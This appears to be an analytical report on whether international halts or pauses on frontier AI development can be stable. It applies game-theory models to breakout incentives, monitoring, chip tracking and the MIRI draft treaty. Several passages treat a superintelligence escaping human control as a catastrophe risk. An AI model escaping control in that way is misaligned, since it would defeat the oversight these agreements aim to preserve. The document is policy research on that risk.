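The ABM Treaty and four of the other five agreements ended or broke down after a party decided it no longer wanted the terms. The response-lag formula shows why monitoring could not prevent this. With the standard payoffs and ρ = 1, an agreement can hold with a response lag of up to 8.3 months. If a party comes to value mutual restraint at 2 instead of 3, because a third country is arming or a new government dislikes the terms, the limit falls to 3.5 months. It can even fall to zero, as it may have for Khrushchev in 1961.

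### Why the record may mislead

As with informal promises, governments mostly choose treaties that they expect to keep. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that many treaties ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway, and that more demanding ones would need stronger enforcement. They were answering scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little because states usually comply with treaties.

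Suppose governments consider 100 possible limits, sign the 20 they find least burdensome and keep 18 of those. Their compliance rate is 90 percent, but that rate doesn't show whether they would have kept the other 80. The same problem arises with the Washington treaty. The US Congress did not fund a fleet up to the treaty limits until the mid-1930s, so the cap may have restricted the American navy less than its budget did.

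Selection can't explain everything. In 1924 the United States sank a battleship about three-quarters finished, using it as a target, because the treaty did not allow it to complete the ship. Reagan's submarine and Iran's centrifuges were real sacrifices too. The Soviet Union, however, signed the biological weapons ban without intending to keep it, at little risk because nobody would inspect. A treaty without inspections therefore doesn't screen out governments that plan to cheat.

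Comparisons between inspected and uninspected treaties have a similar problem. Governments insist on inspections where they most expect cheating, as they did with Iran, so closely inspected agreements may break down more often for reasons unrelated to inspection.

The table leaves out agreements that governments never reached. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side wanted the other to accept a period of weakness in return for a promise, and neither would. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections reveal too much, which would explain some of the other missing cases.

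The six agreements are also far from independent. The United States was a party to all of them, and the Soviet Union or Russia was a party to five. The United States later abandoned the SALT limits, the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal. The agreements' outcomes may therefore reflect changes of government in one country as much as how treaties work in general.

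## Why might a halt on advanced AI development be unstable?

Most of the limits that lasted covered weapons the parties already owned in large numbers, so a few more would not have given any of them a decisive advantage. A halt on frontier AI may be different. If the first country to build superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over every other, a single successful violation would be enough to secure it.

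Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligent systems to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to compress decades of military research into a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 soldiers. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI systems rapidly improve themselves. He argues that nuclear weapons would not protect the country that was behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of small drones could disable its launchers.

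Aschenbrenner argues that a halt on AI would be unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. In his view, the arms control of the 1980s was stable because it left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could overwhelm the other with a crash programme. He thinks a limit of zero would be unstable, as would a limit set while the technology is changing quickly. He also cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a case in which disarmament made things worse, but it is weak support for his argument about breakout because Japan left the treaty openly after giving notice.

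Aschenbrenner doubts that fear of AI would lead the United States and China to sign a safety treaty. A government that takes AI seriously enough to worry about losing control of it will also see that falling months behind could leave it behind permanently, so it has a reason to cheat on a halt as well as a reason to want one. He also expects China to be able to steal American algorithms, or a finished model, unless the laboratories become much more secure. Being able to steal most of what it needs would shorten a violator's breakout time.

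He instead proposes that the United States and its allies build a lead of about two years, use part of it to work on safety, and offer China a deal once it is clear who will win. China would then have little to gain by cheating, but the United States would also have less reason to keep its side of the deal. Stafford and Trager found the same problem when a leader promises to pay a laggard to stay out of the race.

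In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* The think tank pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced plans to reach superintelligence and to invest more than $53 billion.

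### A prize that outlasts the response

The response-lag formula assumes that a cheater's gains stop when its rival responds. The formula below, which is original to this report and not a published result, drops that assumption.

Let *w* be the payoff a side receives every year after a successful breakout, and let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the attempt fails, both sides race from then on.

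1. A side that keeps the halt gets *c* every year, which is worth *c*/ρ.
2. A side that attempts a breakout expects *qw* + (1 − *q*)*p* every year, which is worth [*qw* + (1 − *q*)*p*]/ρ.
3. Both totals contain the same 1/ρ, so it cancels. Keeping the halt is at least as good when

*q* ≤ (*c* − *p*)/(*w* − *p*).

With *c* = 3 and *p* = 1, the limit is 0.5 for a prize of 5 and 0.25 for a prize of 9. With the larger prize, a government does better to break the halt if it thinks it has more than a one in four chance of getting away with it.

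The result no longer depends on the discount rate, so patience doesn't help. In an ordinary repeated game, a patient government keeps its promise because it cares about the years of racing that would follow a violation. Here it also cares about the years of dominance it would gain if the violation succeeded. If a secret programme would cost money for several years before bringing any benefit, patience even makes a government more willing to start one.

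Danger has the opposite effect. Suppose any attempt, successful or not, carries a risk *r* of a catastrophe worth zero to everyone. The attempt is then worth (1 − *r*) times as much, and the limit rises to [*c*/(1 − *r*) − *p*]/(*w* − *p*).

| Risk of catastrophe | Highest tolerable *q* if *w* = 5 | if *w* = 9 | if *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
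| 50% | any | 0.63 | 0.26 |

Gan's payoffs for a pause, which already include the danger, fit the same formula. The limit is (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 0.68, so a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time was enough to deter it.

### How much temptation an agreement can survive

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reached a closely related condition. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and the value of both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. Let *U* be the value of winning the race, *r* the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win. Neither side gains by cheating if

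*U* × (1 − *r*) × *q* < 1.

This is the lasting-prize formula with *c* = 1 and *p* = 0. In their main example, where winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as a cheater's chance of winning stays below 74 percent. They think monitoring could detect a violation fast enough to keep the chance below that, since a cheater whose rival responds at once has a roughly even chance of winning.

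The result depends heavily on what winning is worth.

| Value of winning (*U*) | Highest tolerable chance of winning, at 10% risk | At 33% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | almost any |
| 2 | 56% | 75% |
| 5 | 22% | 30% |
| 10 | 11% | 15% |

If a cheater has even odds of winning and the risk is 10 percent, the agreement fails once *U*, the value of winning relative to cooperating, exceeds about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie chose a *U* of 1.5 as a compromise. A state that mostly wants to keep what it has would put *U* near 1, while one that values every extra unit of territory and resources equally would put it between 2 and 10. The agreement in this example therefore holds for fairly contented states but fails for ambitious ones that put *U* above 2.2.

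Aarne and Petrie's figure for risk is better supported. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. The survey estimate allows for the possibility that governments cooperate, so Aarne and Petrie assume a higher figure for a race without cooperation.

The paper wrongly claims in passing that cooperation is stable, whatever a cheater's odds of winning, once the risk exceeds 1/*U*, where *U* is the value of the prize. Its own inequality puts the threshold at 1 − 1/*U*. If the prize is worth 5, the risk must exceed 80 percent, not 20 percent, for a halt to be stable even when a cheater is certain to win.

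They also acknowledge that the model makes important simplifications. A government would probably prefer being conquered by a rival to being destroyed by AI, so losing a race is less bad than catastrophe, and cheating is somewhat more tempting than the model implies. A cheater far enough ahead could also slow down and use part of its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner wants the United States to do. The risk then depends partly on what the cheater chooses to do, and a large lead reduces it.

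A state that is already ahead may not want to join an agreement to halt. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would refuse, because racing is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement is worth 1. They think such a leader might still find an agreement worthwhile in other conditions. It would join if it put the risk at 17 percent or more, or if the laggard's concessions raised the agreement's value to it by about a tenth.

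### Limits that inspectors check and limits built into chips

Aarne and Petrie asked how AI chips could support an agreement if each one carried a tamper-resistant processor that both sides trusted. The processor could report how a state uses its chips, or block any use that breaks the agreed rules.

With reporting alone, nothing stops a violation, but the other side learns of it quickly and still has unrestricted chips of its own. The detection delay and the reversal time are therefore both short, which keeps the cheater's odds near even. But both sides also have many powerful chips ready for forbidden work, so if the agreement collapsed, an extremely fast and dangerous race could follow. Aarne and Petrie note that this danger might discourage cheating.

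Rules built into chips prevent ordinary violations altogether. But if one state finds a way around them, its rival's chips remain restricted, and the cheater may gain a large advantage before anyone can lift the restrictions. In some versions, the chips also lock unless every major power approves updates, so a power that had freed its own chips could refuse to approve updates for everyone else's. Cheating is therefore less likely under these rules, but it is more likely to succeed if it happens. Aarne and Petrie think the possibility of a sudden, large-scale failure could make states reluctant to accept such rules.

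### Winning may not be worth much

Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that this advantage makes racing irrational. If a project could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might attack the data centres before the project was finished, using cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Better security would not remove the problem, because a rival that could no longer keep pace by spying would have more reason to attack.

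Loss of control also becomes more likely under that premise. A state would gain a decisive lead only if AI improved very rapidly, because other states could keep up with gradual improvement. Rapid improvement also leaves the least time to find out whether methods for controlling the system still work. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier.

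In the lasting-prize formula, all of this lowers *w*. If *w* falls below *c*, cheating doesn't pay even when it is certain to succeed.

The threat of war is a weaker deterrent against a secret breakout than against an open race, because a rival can't attack a project it hasn't found. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need data centres large enough for satellites to see. They also think inspectors could distinguish such a project from ordinary civilian AI, and that countries could keep it separate from their military systems, so monitoring would expose few other secrets. On this view, arms control would be much easier for superintelligence than for military AI as Vaynman and Volpe classify it. Katzke and Futerman concede that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or achieve the same results with much less computation.

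The danger of superintelligence leads to restraint only if each government also expects the other to hold back. In one example, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Losing to China counts as badly as losing control, so the model predicts that the United States will build.

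*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes two similar objections to Aschenbrenner. The first is that his plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate China or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. The second is that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes as the race nears its end, so the disagreement is less about the danger of war than about how to respond to it.

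Even a small risk of catastrophe can remove a country's incentive to break a mutual pause. Suppose the pause has a value of 0, a safe win has a value of 1, and a catastrophe has a value of −*k*. If one country races alone and causes a catastrophe with probability *r*, its expected value is (1 − *r*) − *rk*, which is negative when *r* is above 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

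The calculation doesn't include how badly a country would suffer from losing the race. Fear of a Chinese victory gives the United States a reason to race if it expects China to race, but not a reason to break a halt that China is keeping. The weak point is *k*, because a leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing, or secure his rule for good, may think winning is worth a gamble that his citizens would refuse.

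### When pausing is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues built a model to find out how bad a catastrophe must be before a selfish state prefers to pause. Two states choose once between racing and pausing. A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that both lose *C* instead. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, and the faster state is more likely to win when technological uncertainty, σ, is lower.

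The model gives two thresholds for each state. A state above the lower threshold pauses if its rival does, and a state above the higher one pauses even if its rival races. The table applies the model's equations to two equally advanced states.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
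| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

In the first row, equal rivals always race if *C* is below 1.6, face a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause without needing assurance if it is above 8.9. A smaller prize or more uncertainty about the path to superintelligence makes pausing easier.

A mutual pause may fail if one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both moved at the same speed, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. In their equations, when the catastrophe cost *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though the laggard races, and the laggard races because the leader has paused. A cost of 2 could therefore support a mutual pause between equals but not between these two. Aschenbrenner's healthy lead would give the United States room to slow down, as he hopes, but would not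 by itself make China stop.

This is good evidence that a moratorium can be compatible with self-interest, but weaker evidence that a halt can be. In the model, a pausing state can still build superintelligence first, only more slowly and without risk, so a pause is closer to very careful development than to stopping. The states also choose only once, and the model leaves out monitoring, secret programmes and retaliation.

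Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as more harmful than they once did, and that this makes a moratorium more likely. They point to public letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, President Biden's executive order on AI and the creation of national AI safety institutes. The trend is less steady than they suggest, since President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they accept that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to do more good than harm.

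### RAND's models

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have modelled the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Their results support parts of both arguments.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. Let *f* be the payoff for reaching AGI first and *g* the payoff for coming second. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *h*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

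(0.5 − *x*)(*f* − *g*) > *h*,

and a stag hunt if the cost is larger than that. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a lone accelerator wins 80 percent of the time, so that *x* is 0.2. The left side is 2.4. Both countries accelerate if the shared cost is 1, but at a cost of 3 they could agree not to.

In the repeated version of the game, countries choose between caution and acceleration in each round until one of them reaches AGI, which ends the game. Until then, they earn a return on their AI investment. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, as long as mutual caution brings better returns than mutual acceleration.

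For example, suppose the shared cost is still 1, and each country earns 1 a round if both are cautious, 0.5 if both accelerate and 1.2 if it accelerates alone. The threat to accelerate forever then deters cheating only if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is at most just under a half. Repetition helps here, unlike in the lasting-prize formula, because a country that breaks its promise usually faces the other's response for a while. It helps less as AGI gets closer, much as it does when a repeated game nears a known last round.

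In this model, countries choose between fast and slow development, and one of them always reaches AGI. The model therefore provides little evidence about whether a halt can hold, except that a slower pace may be easier to agree on while AGI is still distant.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the United States and China sabotage each other in the main equilibrium, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI, repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

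### What divides the two camps

Aschenbrenner and his critics mostly agree on the game theory but put different numbers into it. The size of the prize matters more than you might expect from the argument over extinction. In the lasting-prize formula with *w* at 9, raising the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 30 percent raises the tolerable chance of a successful breakout from 27 to 41 percent. Lowering *w* from 9 to 5 raises that tolerable chance to 50 percent, even with no risk of catastrophe.

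Nobody has measured how decisive a lead would be. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of destruction. In the second case, a violator would gain much less over a nuclear-armed rival. Aschenbrenner's list of ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent describes what superintelligence might do, and his Gulf War comparison involved an opponent without nuclear weapons. But if a government thinks there is even a fair chance that a lead would be decisive, the expected gain from breaking a halt can be large.

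Governments can also influence how much a country would gain by breaking out of a halt. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If a country's forces and infrastructure could withstand an AI-enabled attack, a rival would gain less by breaking out.

Specialists' estimates of the risk vary so widely that a government can find a respectable expert to support almost any number it prefers. Roussel and colleagues cite a different result from the same survey that Aarne and Petrie cite. Between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers, depending on how the survey asked the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

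Both governments have to believe in the risk. If *w* is 9 and one government puts the risk at 50 percent, it will keep a halt unless its chance of a successful breakout exceeds 63 percent. If the other thinks there is no risk, it will break the halt once its own chance exceeds 25 percent, however worried the first government is.

Each government must also believe that the other is worried. Suppose *w* is 9 and a breakout would succeed one time in five. An attempt is then worth 2.6, and keeping the halt is worth 3. A side that kept the halt while its rival attempted a breakout would get 0 a year if the rival succeeded and 1 if it failed. If it thinks such an attempt is more than 18 percent likely, it does better to attempt a breakout first. A halt that neither side has any other reason to break can therefore fail because one of them doubts the other. Aschenbrenner had this in mind when he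 mentioned the fear that others would act on the incentive. It is also why Abraham and colleagues think cooperation would need a shared assessment of the risks as well as verification.

### A halt designed against breakout

The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, is meant to make *q* small enough that these disagreements matter less. It would stop development of more capable general AI but let people keep using existing systems.

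The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. It requires states to declare smaller runs, down to 10²², and open them to monitoring. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twenty times the upper limit, so the halt would stop development well below the level companies have already reached. A violator would start far below the danger point, which lengthens the breakout time.

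The training limits depend on knowing where the chips are. The draft would have states move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into registered facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing, and would track new chips from the factory. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned amount of computation. A hidden data centre with 10,000 would reach it in three days, and could finish a run a hundred times larger in less than ten months. So against a state determined to cheat, chip tracking provides most of the protection, and the limit on training mainly helps inspectors recognise a violation at registered sites.

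A state that openly broke the halt, by expelling the inspectors and restarting its registered data centres, would gain only a short head start, because everyone would know at once and its rivals could restart theirs. The race that followed could still be as dangerous as the one Aarne and Petrie describe.

The draft also restricts research, which makes it more demanding than most arms control. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit on computation would gradually become less effective. The agreement would therefore ban research that advances superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, and would monitor researchers as well as machines. A few people with a new idea are much harder to monitor than a building full of chips. Existing knowledge would also remain, including anything a state had learned in secret before signing.

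Finally, under the draft, states would be expected to act against a violator, with measures that could range from sanctions to sabotage and military force. In the lasting-prize formula, a credible threat to destroy the violator's data centres lowers *q*, because detection would then stop the breakout instead of just starting a race. But a nuclear power might not believe that its rivals would bomb its territory, and if they did bomb it, enforcing the halt could cause the war that Katzke and Futerman want the halt to prevent.

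The MIRI researchers think the measures would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them now. They warn that new training methods or more capable AI could weaken the measures, and they say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

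## How does the stability of a pause change with time?

A pause that is hard to break on the day two countries sign it may be easy to break two years later, even if both have kept it. Chip factories keep running, so a violator who starts later has more computing power. Gan models how quickly a pause becomes easier to break and applies the result to a proposal for a five-year pause.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters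 and make their research transparent.

Plan A is mostly a slowdown, with the pause near its end. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would keep scaling up, slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains that the two countries would raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate until the pause. (It gives the length of the pause as about ten years, not five.)

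### Why the same lead buys less time

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats from the first day. It can advance by doing its own research and by picking up what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion.

It needs twice as long as its lag because diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. If *G* is the gap, *a* the follower's own monthly progress and *h* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and all three start from fixed values, then

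catch-up time = (1/*h*) ln(1 + *hG*/*a*).

Suppose a follower is 10 units behind, its own research adds 0.34 units a month, and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts by gaining 1.67 units a month, and at that speed it would catch up in six months. It actually takes 12 months, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap shrinks and near the end relies mostly on its own slow research.

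Gan then lets compute double every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research could run twice as fast after one year of the pause and four times as fast after two. Diffusion doesn't speed up, so catch-up time falls more slowly, from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

Both countries still have the same models as on the first day, and the leader is ahead by the same amount, so nothing visible has changed. But if catching up is decisive, the breakout time *B* has halved, and a response that used to arrive in time now arrives too late.

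### Two limits on monitoring

Gan combines this shrinking window with a game in which two countries decide whether to accept monitoring and whether to comply. With the payoffs from before, each country gets *c* = 2.5 if both comply, *t* = 3.2 if it breaks out while its rival waits, *p* = 1.0 if both race, and *s* = 0.6 if it waits while its rival breaks out.

1. Inspectors find a secret programme at a random time, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The response window *w* is the catch-up time less the time the other country needs to restart. The chance that inspectors find nothing within the window is e^(−*mw*).
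2. A cheater gets *t* if inspectors find nothing in time, and *p* if they do, because the other country then restarts. Complying is at least as good when e^(−*mw*)(*t* − *p*) ≤ *c* − *p*.
3. Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

*m* ≥ (1/*w*) ln[(*t* − *p*)/(*c* − *p*)].

4. With these payoffs the logarithm is 0.383, so a 12-month window requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.
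5. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.056, or one finding every 18 months.

The two limits are equal when the window is 6.89 months long. With any shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Average wait for a finding that deters cheating (months) | Value of complying after paying for monitoring |
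|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They begin to prefer racing at month 18.9, although inspectors could still deter cheating after that date.

The date moves a long way when one input changes.

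| Change | Last month in which both countries can support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

At double the cost, the pause would need a window of 13.8 months, but it has only 12 even on the first day. At half the cost, the date is month 31.8 because Gan's example assumes a 36-month pause. After that, the leader's scheduled restart comes before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

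Each extra month of reversal time (ℓ) shortens the agreement by about four months. Catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month each month, so it reaches the two countries' new, longer minimum about four months earlier.

The safety research affects stability by changing the payoffs. Without a special term in the agreement, the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. If both countries commit to the same programme and verify it, the chance of a catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause falls from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. Gan applies that cut to the 10 percent risk assumed in the game, which raises *c* from 2.5 to 2.6. Complying is then worth more, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring. The shortest workable window falls to 5.44 months. Gan acknowledges that this result shows only the rough size of the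 effect, because the risk cut comes from a simulation and the 10 percent is an assumption.

### Why a deterred breakout would often succeed

Monitoring can miss 68 percent of breakout attempts and still just deter them. A breakout has a payoff of 3.2 if it is missed and 1.0 if it is detected, so the expected payoff is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

Inspectors would need an average of 0.19 findings a month, six times the minimum, to hold a first-day breakout to a 10 percent chance of success. Monitoring at that rate would cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a first-day breakout would succeed about half the time.

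A cautious government may therefore refuse a pause that passes Gan's test, which covers whether the rival has a reason to cheat. The government may care just as much about what happens if the rival cheats anyway.

### Why near-equal rivals do worse

Gan finds that a pause is harder for two evenly matched countries, even though neither starts with an advantage to protect. A follower that learns mostly from the leader slows down as it catches up, which gives the leader time to respond. But a follower with plenty of its own compute doesn't slow down, and its research speeds up as it adds chips.

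| Rivals | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which both can support the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, follower relies on diffusion for 81% of its initial progress | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months apart, follower relies on diffusion for 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months apart, equal compute and no diffusion | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal in everything, a 9-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
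| Equal in everything, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal in everything, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

When two countries have equal compute but one is six months behind, deterring the follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would let them start a pause, but by Gan's formula the pause would last only about five months.

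If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. Whether the pause holds then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive, which nobody knows. If a six-month lead is enough, no pause between equals holds at the baseline cost.

Unequal stakes can also shorten the time a pause remains workable. In the main example, each country would get half of the control in a contested race. If the leader would get 55 percent instead, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from a successful breakout, and the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to 2.9. The better a leader expects to do in a race, the harder it may be to keep the follower in the agreement.

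### When the danger is too great to respond

In the lasting-prize formula, greater danger makes a pause more stable because a breakout might kill the winner too. In Gan's game, danger can also make the pause less stable, because the pause relies on a country being willing to race if it catches another cheating, and danger makes it less willing.

Gan assigns a 40 percent risk of catastrophe to a mutual race in the game, but in the underlying scenario a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent risk. At 80 percent, a race is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 and waiting is worth at least 0, so the leader would rather let the follower win than race it. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

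Safety research done during the pause gradually lowers the risk of a later race. After 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes believable, and both countries can support the pause from then until month 10.4. The first six months are the most dangerous because the threat is not yet believable.

If a race has only a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth much less. The pause then fails almost immediately at the baseline cost of monitoring and lasts until month 5.3 at half that cost.

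These results depend on racing being the only possible response to a violation. A government too frightened to restart its own programme might still impose sanctions or sabotage the violator's data centres, as the MIRI researchers propose. That would avoid the problem of making a threat to race credible, but a threat to attack a nuclear power is also hard to make credible.

### How much weight the dates can bear

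Gan chose the monitoring cost as well as the payoffs, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust, because it requires only that a secret programme's research capacity grows while the frontier stands still. When Gan lengthened the main phase of AI development from 18 months to 36, the date moved only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

The cost of monitoring could be too high or too low. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. They put the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, which might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If these estimates are right, the cost of monitoring is unlikely to end the agreement after 19 months.

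But Gan's cost covers only resources, not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also lists leaks of sensitive information among the costs of its halt. A pause needs closer monitoring as the window shrinks, so if closer monitoring reveals more secrets, the real cost rises over the course of the pause.

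The game also covers only one review period at a time. Gan suggests that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, because each side would have more future cooperation to lose. They could also make it harder. The 2.5 that each country gets from complying assumes that the pause runs to its end, but if both can calculate that support will run out in month 18.9, they should expect a race after that. If this lowered the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.0, the shortest workable window would rise from 6.9 to 21 months, and the pause would fail on its first day. This resembles the problem of a known last round, though safety research done before the breakdown would reduce the problem by making the later race less dangerous.

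The model also leaves out false alarms, since its inspectors report only real violations. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, so the model gives the latest date at which cooperation is possible but doesn't predict that cooperation will last until then.

### Testing the five-year pause

The longest pause that Gan finds both countries can support is under three years, while Plan A's pause lasts five. Gan does not calculate a 60-month pause, but extending the main example to that length moves the half-cost date only from month 31.8 to about month 37, or to about month 42 with matched safety research. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the baseline for the agreement to last until the scheduled restart protects it.

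But Plan A differs from the example in ways that change the result. In Gan's model, the secret programme gains compute every month. Under Plan A, inspectors in the chip factories would ensure that all new chips went to audited data centres, so a state could cheat secretly only with chips it had already hidden. Astral Codex Ten puts these at 1.5 percent of the total at most. If the hidden stock doesn't grow and algorithms don't improve, Gan's window stays the same length for the whole pause.

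Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a state would need more than a decade to turn this hidden 1.5 percent into a decisive advantage. That is far longer than Gan's 12 months, but the tasks differ. Gan's follower has to catch up with a frozen rival, mostly by learning from it, while the AI Futures Project's violator has to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The estimates differ mainly because of a disagreement about *B*.

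In other respects, Plan A is harder to sustain than Gan's main example. By 2035 the two countries would be close to equals, because they would have raised their capability ceiling together for several years and shared the resulting models. They would also pause near the top of Gan's capability scale, where the same compute produces research ten times as fast as at the level where Gan's pause begins, so a hidden programme that used AI researchers might need few chips.

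Better algorithms could eventually make a pause harder to enforce, even if inspectors tracked every chip. Astral Codex Ten expects that training a dangerous AI will eventually take only the hardware of a university laboratory, and then anyone could hide a few suitable machines. It gives this as one reason to finish the pause within a few decades. The others are the hidden chips and the tendency of agreements to collapse for political reasons, as New START and the Iran deal did.

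### Bargains under shifting power

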